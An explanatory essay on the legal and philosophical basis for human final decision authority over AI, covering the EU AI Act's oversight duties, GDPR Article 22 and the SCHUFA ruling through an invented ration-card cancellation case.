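# Human final decision authority over AI: its basis in law and philosophy

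## What it means for a human to have the final decision

Human final decision authority over artificial intelligence is a person's power to decide a case on which an AI system has produced a recommendation, score or draft. The system's output binds nobody until the person adopts it. Some laws require this, while others require something weaker under a similar name. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which means that someone must monitor the system and be able to disregard, override or stop it, but need not decide each case. In India, whether a person must make the final decision can fall under Article 21 of the Constitution, which lets the state take away life or personal liberty only by a procedure established by law.

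An invented case will help distinguish these arrangements. A district welfare office in India keeps the list of households with a ration card, which entitles them to subsidised grain. Every month an AI system compares the list with tax, land and vehicle records. It recommends cancelling the card of a family of five because the records show a lorry in the father's name, but the lorry belongs to another man with the same name. The office's rules require an official to sign any cancellation before it takes effect.

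Suppose an AI system recommends cancelling a family's grain ration card. The official decides if she reads the file, calls the family and reaches her own answer, treating the recommendation as one piece of evidence. She merely approves if the rules require only her consent to the system's answer. She has a veto if the card lapses after seven days unless she blocks the cancellation. She supervises if cancellations go out without her while she watches the totals, looks into odd cases and can switch the system off. If she falls ill for two weeks and nobody replaces her, the family keeps its grain where cancellation requires her decision or approval, but loses it where she can only veto or supervise.

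Most of these arrangements already exist in workplaces, as do some in which the human has even less say. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers who use AI, found clinicians who kept the final decision while software suggested diagnoses, workers who had to explain an AI system's decisions to customers, and others whose work an AI system directed. A clerk at the ration office who tells the family why its card has stopped working is like the workers who dealt with customers, because she has to answer for a decision she had no part in.

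An office can move from one arrangement to another by changing its rules, without changing the software. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts a workplace where a manager chooses whether to adopt the system's recommendations with one where the same recommendations become default assignments that employees must justify overriding. Authority also applies to particular actions, as *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out. The official may have the power to refuse this cancellation but not to change the score at which the system flags a household.

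### In the loop and on the loop

Two phrases describe most of the ways a human can have the final decision. A human is *in the loop* when no decision takes effect until a human has made or approved it. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by default and a human watches and can intervene. The phrases have a long history in the debate on autonomous weapons, and people now use them loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) criticizes the use of "human in the loop" for both an annotator who labels training examples for a learning system and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

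Building on an earlier formulation by Laux, Baum and Laux classify human involvement by what it causes. Involvement is constitutive when the process cannot produce a decision without the human. It is corrective when the process produces decisions by default and the human can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux compare the constitutive human to a gate and the corrective one to a switch. A scale of automation from 2000 places the two at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. On that scale, the step from level 5 to level 6 is one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind. The example of the official who is ill for a fortnight supports their view, because decisions would stop at level 5 and continue at level 6.

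The distinction between constitutive and corrective roles is purely causal, so it does not indicate how well a human performs either one. A mandatory sign-off is constitutive even when it has become routine. An official who clicks "approve" on every file without reading it is still in the loop, but that does not make her an overseer. Baum and Laux classify oversight, in the AI Act's sense, as corrective. An overseer in this sense is someone prepared and positioned to monitor the system and step in. A well-run corrective arrangement may therefore protect people better than a perfunctory sign-off. Their definition of the constitutive role also includes people with no authority to decide, because it requires only a necessary "contribution". For example, a typist meets the definition if the system cannot run without her data entry.

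A human's role can differ from one process to another within the same system. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that waits for the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. In the ration office, the official is in the loop for cancellations, but no human chooses which households the system flags. If the office also let the system sort new applications, and officials never saw the ones with low scores, no human would decide those applications.

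Timing also matters for a human on the loop. She may watch in real time, review the logs afterwards, or set limits in advance, such as barring the system from cancelling the card of any household with an infant. Reviewing the logs can improve next month's run but can't restore the grain a household has already missed. If the office holds each week's cancellations until someone has reviewed them, Baum and Laux count this as real-time monitoring, since the reviewer can still stop a decision before it takes effect.

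### Formal and effective authority

The rules can require the official's signature without giving her control over the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority in firms, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. The official has formal authority because a cancellation needs her signature, but she has real authority only if she has the time, information, competence and freedom to refuse.

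Aghion and Tirole built a model that explains why a sensible superior may sign without looking. The superior learns the facts of a case with probability E, and a higher E costs her more effort. The subordinate learns them with probability e and proposes the option that suits him best. If the superior knows the facts, she picks her own best option, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate knows them, his proposal is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests coincide. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

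EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The subordinate effectively decides a share (1 − E)e of cases. Suppose an official can properly look into one file in ten, and a system makes a recommendation for every file. Then E is 0.1 and e is 1, so the system effectively decides 90% of the cases, although the official signs all of them. This can happen even if she isn't lazy, because doing nothing is worth zero in the model. As long as α is positive, an official who knows nothing about a case does better on average by approving the recommendation.

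The model fits the ration office less well here, because a welfare system has no career or perks to pursue. Instead, α has to stand for how well what the designers built the system to find, such as savings, matches what the official is there to protect. Nothing guarantees that the match is good enough. If the official does nothing, the family keeps its grain, whereas a wrong cancellation may leave it hungry. An official who cannot check a file therefore has reason to sign only if the system's recommendations do more good than harm on average. The model assumes that they do, but a real office would have to test this.

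Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what a person needs in order to be effective as an overseer: causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Their subject is oversight, but the conditions carry over to an official who signs. Her formal authority comes apart from effective authority in any of these circumstances:

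- She has 300 files to clear in an eight-hour day, which leaves 96 seconds for each.
- Her screen shows the word "ineligible" and a score, but not the lorry's registration, so she cannot discover the namesake.
- Nobody has trained her to interpret the score or told her when she should depart from it.
- She must write a justification for each refusal and none for an approval, or her manager holds refusals against her.
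- Her refusal changes nothing, because the next monthly run cancels the card anyway. Sterz and colleagues speak of "pseudo-options" and give a broken stop button as an example.
- Her targets reward cancellations, so she has no wish to look for mistakes.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* adds the requirement that the person deciding be able to ask for further checks. An official who cannot order a home visit has to either approve the AI's recommendation without checking it or guess at the right decision.

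Several of these conditions tend to fail together. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, a Polish system sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers at the employment offices had the authority to override the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

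In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a system matched tax data with the income welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, since staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the system. That explanation seems too simple, because volume targets also reduce the time available for checking, and it is hard for an outsider to tell whether an official neglected a review out of indifference or because of pressure to meet the targets.

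### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Even an official with time and freedom may rely too heavily on a machine's recommendation, a tendency called automation bias. Sterz and colleagues quote a standard description, in which people use the machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, an official who reads "ineligible" might stop looking for the fact that would overturn it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests that this happens because a computer's recommendation can seem infallible and because an official may hope to reduce her own responsibility by following it. Experiments have found the bias in radiologists at every level of experience.

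Rubber-stamping means approving a system's output without examining it, so that the human decides only in name. Automation bias can lead to it, but the two can also occur separately. An official who distrusts the system may still stamp its recommendations because she has only 96 seconds to decide. Another may spend ten minutes on a file and read everything in it as confirmation of the score. More staff would help the first official but do little for the second, who trusts the score too much.

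In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Wagner coined the term "quasi-automation" for an otherwise completely automated system that includes a human only as a rubber stamp. The paper examines self-driving cars, border searches based on passenger records, and content moderation on social media. A high rate of agreement between the human and the system does not by itself show quasi-automation. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, but a good tool with careful users could produce the same figure.

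A system can also influence a decision before the human signs it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system can shape the judgment of the person who remains responsible by redistributing attention and confidence. Baum and Laux propose asking whether the human could have formed the same judgment by independent means. An official who knows the district and its families probably could, but one who has spent years looking only at files the system flagged may have come to see poverty and fraud much as the system classifies them, which would make her less valuable as an independent check.

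### Where the demand comes from

The demand for a human decision is older than the current AI laws. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) describes its long history as both a constitutional right and a technical requirement, and finds it in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The usual European reference for AI is *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The first of its seven requirements is "human agency and oversight", under which AI systems should empower people to make informed decisions and should be properly overseen. The guidelines don't require a person to decide every case. They accept a human in the loop, a human on the loop, or a human "in command", who supervises at a high level and decides when and how to use the system. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a commentary in the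 legal newsletter In Principle, traces the requirement to respect for human autonomy and follows it from the guidelines into the recitals of the AI Act, whose Article 14 makes it a duty.

Much of the research on oversight values human authority for its results, whereas respect for autonomy seems to be a reason to value it regardless of them. Sterz and colleagues start from the assumption that oversight should not be an end in itself, and they make reducing risk its main objective. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, include that objective in their definition and judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, the value of requiring an official's signature depends on the errors the official catches, minus those the official introduces. That value could be negative, since organisations often buy AI systems expecting them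 to outperform the people who then have to check them.

In Principle holds that European lawmakers chose to give humans primacy despite such doubts, and describes the human as the "final arbiter" even where a system's abilities exceed human ones. The commentary also gives a practical reason: only humans can understand the wider context in which a system operates. Adam-Prassl considers motives for the right to a human decision, ranging from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right has failed on all of them. He wants the law to foster human agency by other means as well.

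Human authority might be valuable for its results or in itself. Suppose we knew from a careful count that fewer families wrongly lost their grain when the system cancelled cards on its own than when the official had to sign. If her authority matters only for its results, the office should stop requiring her signature. If it matters in itself, the family still has a claim to a human decision, and anyone who defends that claim has to explain what the family gains from it and why that gain justifies more families going hungry by mistake.

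## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems in order to reduce harm. It gives nobody a right to a human decision and does not mention human autonomy or dignity. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) contrasts it with the EU's earlier ethics guidelines, which tied oversight to human autonomy. Article 14 therefore justifies oversight by its results. If requiring a human signature did more harm than good, the article would give an office no reason to keep the requirement, though the office would still need some other effective form of oversight.

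The duty applies only to high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The others appear in Annex III of the Act, an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain each use. If a welfare office in the EU used the ration-card system to cancel benefits, the system would fall under Annex III, which includes systems that evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits.

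### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's online text of *Article 14*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design an AI system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, which includes giving them a suitable interface. The provider is the company that develops the system or has it developed and markets it. A screen that showed an official only the word "ineligible" and a score would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

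The AI Act's rule on human oversight begins with what a vendor must build. *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law* traces this to the Act being modeled on product safety law and data protection law. The Act has no chapter on public authorities, and it does not directly address several problems that administrative lawyers have raised, such as how officials should review an automated decision before the case reaches a court.

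Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. A vendor who knows that welfare offices are short of staff could hardly call rubber-stamping unforeseeable. Paragraph 2 places most weight on oversight where risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, documentation and accuracy. In the welfare office, for example, the official is there to catch false matches that still occur despite better data.

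Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a screen that displays the vehicle record behind each recommendation. It can also identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, such as a second review whenever a household includes an infant. Either type alone is enough, so a provider may leave much of the work to the deployer. Corrêa and colleagues cite this division of duties as one reason the Act only partly delivers the fairness that people expect from oversight.

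Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies, such as a sudden jump in cancellations in one village;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives information or recommendations and a person decides;
- interpret the output correctly, which for the official includes knowing what a score of 80 means;
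- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

All five are abilities, and paragraph 4 doesn't require anyone to use them. The provider may have met its duty to an official who could override every recommendation but never does. The wording on automation bias is particularly modest, because it requires only that she can remain aware of the tendency, and she could know that she trusts a screen too much and still go on trusting it. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight. Paragraph 4 deals at length with causal power and knowledge, touches on self-control through the point about bias, and leaves out intentions, so it would do little about targets that reward the official for cancelling cards.

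### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 is the only part of Article 14 that requires people to confirm a system's output before the deployer acts on it. It covers remote biometric identification systems, which identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The deployer may take no action or decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if the law allowed a stadium to use such a system and it matched a spectator to a list of banned fans, a guard who had checked the match could not turn her away because of it until a second qualified person had separately confirmed it.

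The word "separately" is important. If each checker misses one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same one 4% of the time. If the second checker just follows the first, both will miss it 20% of the time, so the second check adds nothing. Real pairs probably fall somewhere in between, because a face that misleads one person is likely to mislead another.

Paragraph 5 has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The two-person check does not apply there if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception removes the check where a mistake may harm the person most. The rest of Article 14 still applies, and Article 26 adds a safeguard for searches of recorded material. Police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone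 based solely on the output of such a search. One officer's genuine assessment could presumably satisfy that rule.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This partly protects an official's effective authority as well as her formal authority. If an office's managers prohibited overrides, as some did in the Polish system for sorting job seekers, the office would not be giving its overseers the authority that Article 26 requires.

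The deployer must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also tell people when a system from Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. The European family would therefore learn that an AI system had been used in its case, but Article 26 would not entitle it to a decision by a human.

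The Act leaves many decisions about oversight to the deployer. Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when carrying out the provider's measures. The Act sets no maximum number of files per day, and Corrêa and colleagues criticise it for having no provisions on how long a person should spend overseeing a system and too few on the organisation around that person. An office might argue that 96 seconds a file, with good training, counts as "necessary support". A regulator could disagree, but would have to decide how much time is enough without guidance from the Act. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes how teams in firms point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough to meet the duty.

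### Whether Article 14 reserves decisions to humans

Some read Article 14 as a much stronger rule. Chowdhary (2025), in *Do We Need a Right Against Automated Justice?*, takes it to mean that a human "must always retain responsibility for legal outcomes" and concludes that it prohibits fully automated judicial decisions. Chowdhary, a judicial officer in India, proposes that India adopt a similar constitutional safeguard.

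Article 14 contains no such prohibition. It requires that a human be able to override the system, and a system that acts by default can meet that requirement. The overseer's power to "reverse" an output suggests that the output may already have had an effect. In Baum and Laux's terms, the human role that Article 14 requires is corrective, so the human need not approve every decision.

Other provisions also suggest that Article 14 does not require human approval of every decision. Article 26 refers to high-risk systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions", so the lawmakers expected some of these systems to decide. Recital 53, part of the Act's preamble, likewise refers to decision-making "whether human or automated". Where the lawmakers wanted to reserve a decision to humans, as with biometric matches, they did so explicitly. If Article 14 already required human approval of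 every decision, its paragraph 5 would have needed to add only the second person, and the ban on police decisions based solely on a search of recorded material would have been largely unnecessary.

A European welfare office could therefore let an AI system cancel benefits without an official's signature and still comply with Article 14, provided that competent people could monitor, override and stop the system effectively. Other laws might forbid this, particularly Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts solely automated decisions about people.

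Chowdhary's reading is more plausible for courts than for welfare offices. According to *Recital 61*, AI may support judges but should not replace them, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret the articles of an EU law, but it cannot create a prohibition that the articles lack. Someone defending Chowdhary could read the recital together with Article 14, which aims to protect fundamental rights, including the right to a fair trial. If a trial without a human judge can never be fair, no stop button would make oversight of an automated court effective. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which alone can interpret the Act authoritatively, might accept that argument.

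The argument depends heavily on the word "effectively", though. Article 5 lists the Act's prohibitions, and automated judging is not among them. The Commission states in its draft guidelines that classing a system as high-risk does not prohibit its use. *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, the Commission's list of examples for courts, classes as high-risk a system that drafts decisions in small claims or orders for payment. Such tools fall under point 8(a) of Annex III, which covers systems intended to assist judicial authorities and so presupposes a judge to assist. (Chowdhary cites point 5(c) instead, but that point concerns life and health insurance.) A firm rule that a judge must decide would have to come from elsewhere, such as the law on fair trials.

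Copying Article 14 word for word into Indian law would not create the right Chowdhary wants. Under that right, no automated system alone could make a legal decision, particularly one affecting fundamental rights. The parties would learn whenever a court used AI, and a human would review the output and bear final responsibility.

### Systems that only advise

A system can appear in Annex III and still avoid the high-risk class. Under *Article 6*, paragraph 3, this happens where it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

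- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type or finding duplicates;
- it improves the result of something a human has already completed, such as the style of a written decision;
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as unusual marks from one teacher, and does not replace or influence the completed assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or searching files before anyone assesses them.

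A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. Profiling means evaluating personal aspects, such as someone's economic situation or reliability, by automated means.

The exemption releases both provider and deployer from the Act's obligations for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26. A vendor therefore has a reason to call its product an adviser and to insist that the customer's staff make every decision. If regulators accepted the label, claiming that a human decides would free the vendor from its duty to make that human capable of deciding. The official would still sign the decision, but these articles would not require anyone to give her a screen that explained the score or the training to understand it.

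The Commission tries to prevent this in its draft guidelines. Under them, a provider cannot escape the class simply by requiring a human to take part, because human involvement does not change what a system is for. A system that gives a specific recommendation on a case plays a "decisive role", which goes beyond preparatory work. The ration-card system would not count as preparatory, because it recommends cancelling a particular family's card. It would probably also count as profiling, because it uses the household's records to infer its economic situation.

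In the Commission's examples for courts, whether a tool can use the exemption depends on its exact task. A tool that sorts incoming claims into contract and inheritance cases can use it. The tool loses the exemption if it also recommends whether a claim is admissible, beyond purely technical checks, even if court staff review the recommendation afterwards. A tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and points out factual questions the draft does not seem to address may qualify, as long as it does not suggest how to answer them.

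The nature and degree of human involvement may still support a provider's argument that a system performs only a limited or preparatory function, according to the law firm Freshfields. Providers make the first assessment themselves. They must document it before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. If the authorities later find that a provider misclassified a system, they can reclassify it, and they can fine the provider if it did so to avoid the rules.

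A vendor could also change the product. In the ration case, it could remove the recommendation but still show the vehicle record that wrongly linked a father to another man's lorry. It could then argue that the tool only prepares the file, since Recital 53 gives linking data as an example of a preparatory task. But the bad link was the original mistake, and an official with 96 seconds to spend would probably still cancel the card. The argument might well fail, because the Commission wants authorities to interpret the conditions narrowly and to consider whether the system materially influences the outcome. The Commission also wants them to assess connected modules and AI agents together when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, which makes it harder to split one advisory system into several tools that look harmless.

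The incentive can do some good, because a vendor that really limits its system to finding the relevant rules and documents leaves more of the judgment to the official than one whose system prints "ineligible" at the top of the file. The danger is that a vendor will change only the product's description, and the official will go on relying on the product as before.

### The delay, the guidelines and the standards

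None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the official reasons. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

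The Omnibus changed when the oversight duties apply but not what they require. The Commission's text of Article 14 shows no amendment, and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged. The delay could also leave more systems outside these duties, because a high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities are subject to a further rule. A private employer could therefore use a hiring system put on the market in early 2027 for years without having to provide the oversight that Article 14 describes.

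The official guidance is also incomplete. Article 6 required the European Commission to issue guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May, and in September its *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* still referred to it as a draft. The final version will not be binding and will cover only which systems are high-risk. In the general part of the draft guidelines (2026), the Commission promises other guidelines on how to meet the requirements, where an office might find out what Article 14 requires of it.

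Technical standards could supply more detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, the law presumes that its system meets the corresponding requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes the delays in producing these standards. The Commission requested them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. The two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) took what they called an exceptional decision to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, hoping to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems.

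Part 3 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers human oversight. The German standards institute published this draft European standard on 7 August and opened it to public comment until 7 October. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard's contents as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector. The standard is primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Given that scope, it may specify how a vendor should design the official's screen, but it seems less likely to specify how many officials the office should employ.

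### How to tell whether oversight is effective

The main scholarly criticism of Article 14 is that it requires effective oversight but provides no way to measure it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. After a failure, an organisation can always claim that whatever it did was the best option available. A conscientious small business, meanwhile, cannot be sure it has done enough and may decide not to use AI at all.

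Langer and colleagues compare two ways of testing human oversight. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to ask whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This is inexpensive, and a firm can repeat it after every update, but the firm can pass even if its overseers catch no mistakes. The second tests how overseers perform by giving them a set of outputs, some of them wrong, and recording whether they notice the errors and override them correctly.

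The second method takes a lot of work. Suppose an auditor adds 20 false recommendations to the official's files and she catches 15, or 75%. With so few errors, her true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 51% and 91%, so she might be a useful check or close to a coin toss. With 200 planted errors and 150 catches, the range narrows to between 68% and 81%. But if one file in ten contains a planted error, that test takes 2,000 files, or almost seven working days at her usual 300 a day. The auditor would also have to count the correct recommendations the official refused, since an official who refused everything would catch every error. The result would apply only to that official, that version of the system and that caseload.

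Even a precise result would not settle whether she complies, because Article 14 does not specify whether 75% is enough. For some of the risks, an error is also hard to define. A false match with a lorry is clearly an error, but Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so two auditors could count different mistakes in the same files. Corrêa and colleagues add that people want overseers to bring accountability and empathy to a decision, which a catch rate does not measure.

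The vagueness can be defended as deliberate and sensible. Article 14 covers both exam marking and the control of water supplies, and a single numerical standard for both would be absurd. Langer and colleagues themselves stress that what oversight requires depends on the context. This is a good reason not to set one number for every system, but it does not justify having no number for benefit decisions. A regulator could at least require benefit offices to measure how many wrongful cancellations their officials catch.

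A more practical reply, suggested by Langer and colleagues, is to start with a checklist and add an empirical test when the checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. An office where everyone has a training certificate but nobody has time to read would pass the checklist and never be tested. It would be safer to base the decision to test on the stakes. If a system can take away a family's food, its overseers should be tested even if they pass the checklist.

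The Act may also lead to better tools. In Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer acknowledges that training will not help much if nobody can understand how a system reaches its results, but suggests that the Act's requirements may push developers to study the problem. Vendors have more reason to invest in this research if someone will eventually test whether officials can use their explanations to find mistakes than if a certificate and a stop button are enough to comply.

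## The European right not to be subject to a solely automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone. Under Article 22, a family whose benefits a system has cancelled can complain to a data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation. Article 14 of the AI Act places a duty on those who build AI systems, and the family cannot use it to demand that a person decide. The AI Act's oversight duties do not apply yet, whereas Article 22 already does.

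The family doesn't have to invoke the right. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice read Article 22 as a "prohibition in principle". An office that lets a system cancel benefits on its own may therefore break the law even if nobody objects. This matters because many families would never learn that no human had looked at their case.

### The rule and its exceptions

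Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a decision about a person is based solely on automated processing of personal data and has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Cancelling someone's ration card would clearly be significant enough, but recommending a film would not.

A solely automated decision is nevertheless lawful in three situations:

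- it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, as a law on monitoring tax evasion might;
- the person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to make such a decision must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. For decisions that a law authorises, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law, but the CJEU held that they must include at least the same three. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

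Article 22's general rule puts a human in the loop, because the organisation may not take the decision without one. Under the exceptions, the organisation may automate the decision, and a human reviews it only afterwards, if the person affected asks. The GDPR gives the organisation a month to report what it has done about such a request, and up to two months more if the request is complex, which could be too long for a family that needs grain this week.

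### Why a credit score can be a decision

Firms often say that their software only advises and that a person decides. SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, made this argument about its credit scores. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman known in the case as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase some she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions.

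The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse refused to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ challenged the refusal before the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU went through the three conditions:

1. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but the preamble says that it may include a "measure", and the term covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts with legal effects. It is broad enough to include a calculated probability that a person will repay.
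2. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, by profiling OQ. Nobody disputed this.
3. The score affected her significantly, because lenders drew "strongly" on such scores. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank that received an insufficient score refused the loan in almost all cases.

Whether the decision was solely automated depends on which step counts as the decision. A loan officer may have taken part in the bank's refusal, but no human took part in producing the score. The CJEU treated the score as the decision, so it did not need to ask what the loan officer had done.

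The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 by calling its score preparatory. SCHUFA would then not owe OQ the information that people can demand about automated decisions. The bank might owe her that information but generally could not provide it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling still allows credit scores, but a company needs one of the three exceptions to produce a score on which a lender draws strongly. In SCHUFA's case, the only possible basis was a provision of German law on scoring. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with EU law, and the CJEU left it to that court to decide.

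### What remains of the claim that a machine only advises

After SCHUFA, a company cannot defend itself just by saying that someone else takes the last step. It has to show how much weight that person gives to its output. The CJEU set no threshold for when a lender draws "strongly" on a score, and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders do. Another scoring company could argue that its customers treat a score as one factor among many, and a court would then have to examine how those customers use the scores.

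This may be hard to establish because a high rate of agreement with a system does not prove that people rely on it, as with the Spanish tool VioGén. Suppose that officials cancel 98 of every 100 ration cards that a system flags. The office could find out why by giving officials some of the same files without the recommendation. If they then cancelled only 60 cards in 100, the recommendation would seem to account for the other 38. If they still cancelled 97, they would probably be deciding for themselves.

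It is less clear whether SCHUFA applies to a system that an office uses for its own decisions. On a broad reading, any recommendation is a decision if the official draws strongly on it. On a narrow reading, the CJEU treated the score as a decision because three parties were involved and the person affected would otherwise have lacked legal protection. A welfare office that uses a system and cancels the benefit itself can't shift responsibility to another party, so a court could simply ask whether its official had any real part in the decision.

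The broad and narrow readings would usually give the same answer for an official who signs without looking. If she studies the file and still gives great weight to the score, the broad reading would bring her decision under Article 22, but the narrow one probably would not. The narrow reading seems better when a single office produces the score and makes the decision, since the gap in protection that worried the CJEU does not arise there. But under that reading, whether Article 22 applies depends entirely on whether her review was real.

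### The right to an explanation

A person can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract at €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that heard her case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

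The CJEU held that people subject to such decisions have a "genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step is sufficient, because few people could understand either. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must ask an authority or a court to decide by balancing the interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

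In the ration case, a suitable explanation might be: "We would not have cancelled your card if no lorry had been registered in the father's name." The family would see at once that the office had confused the father with someone else. A list of 40 variables and their weights would contain more information but be less useful. Even a good explanation needs someone to act on it. Mike (2026) concludes that explainable AI is legally necessary for contesting a decision under Article 22, but insufficient without genuine human oversight and other institutional safeguards.

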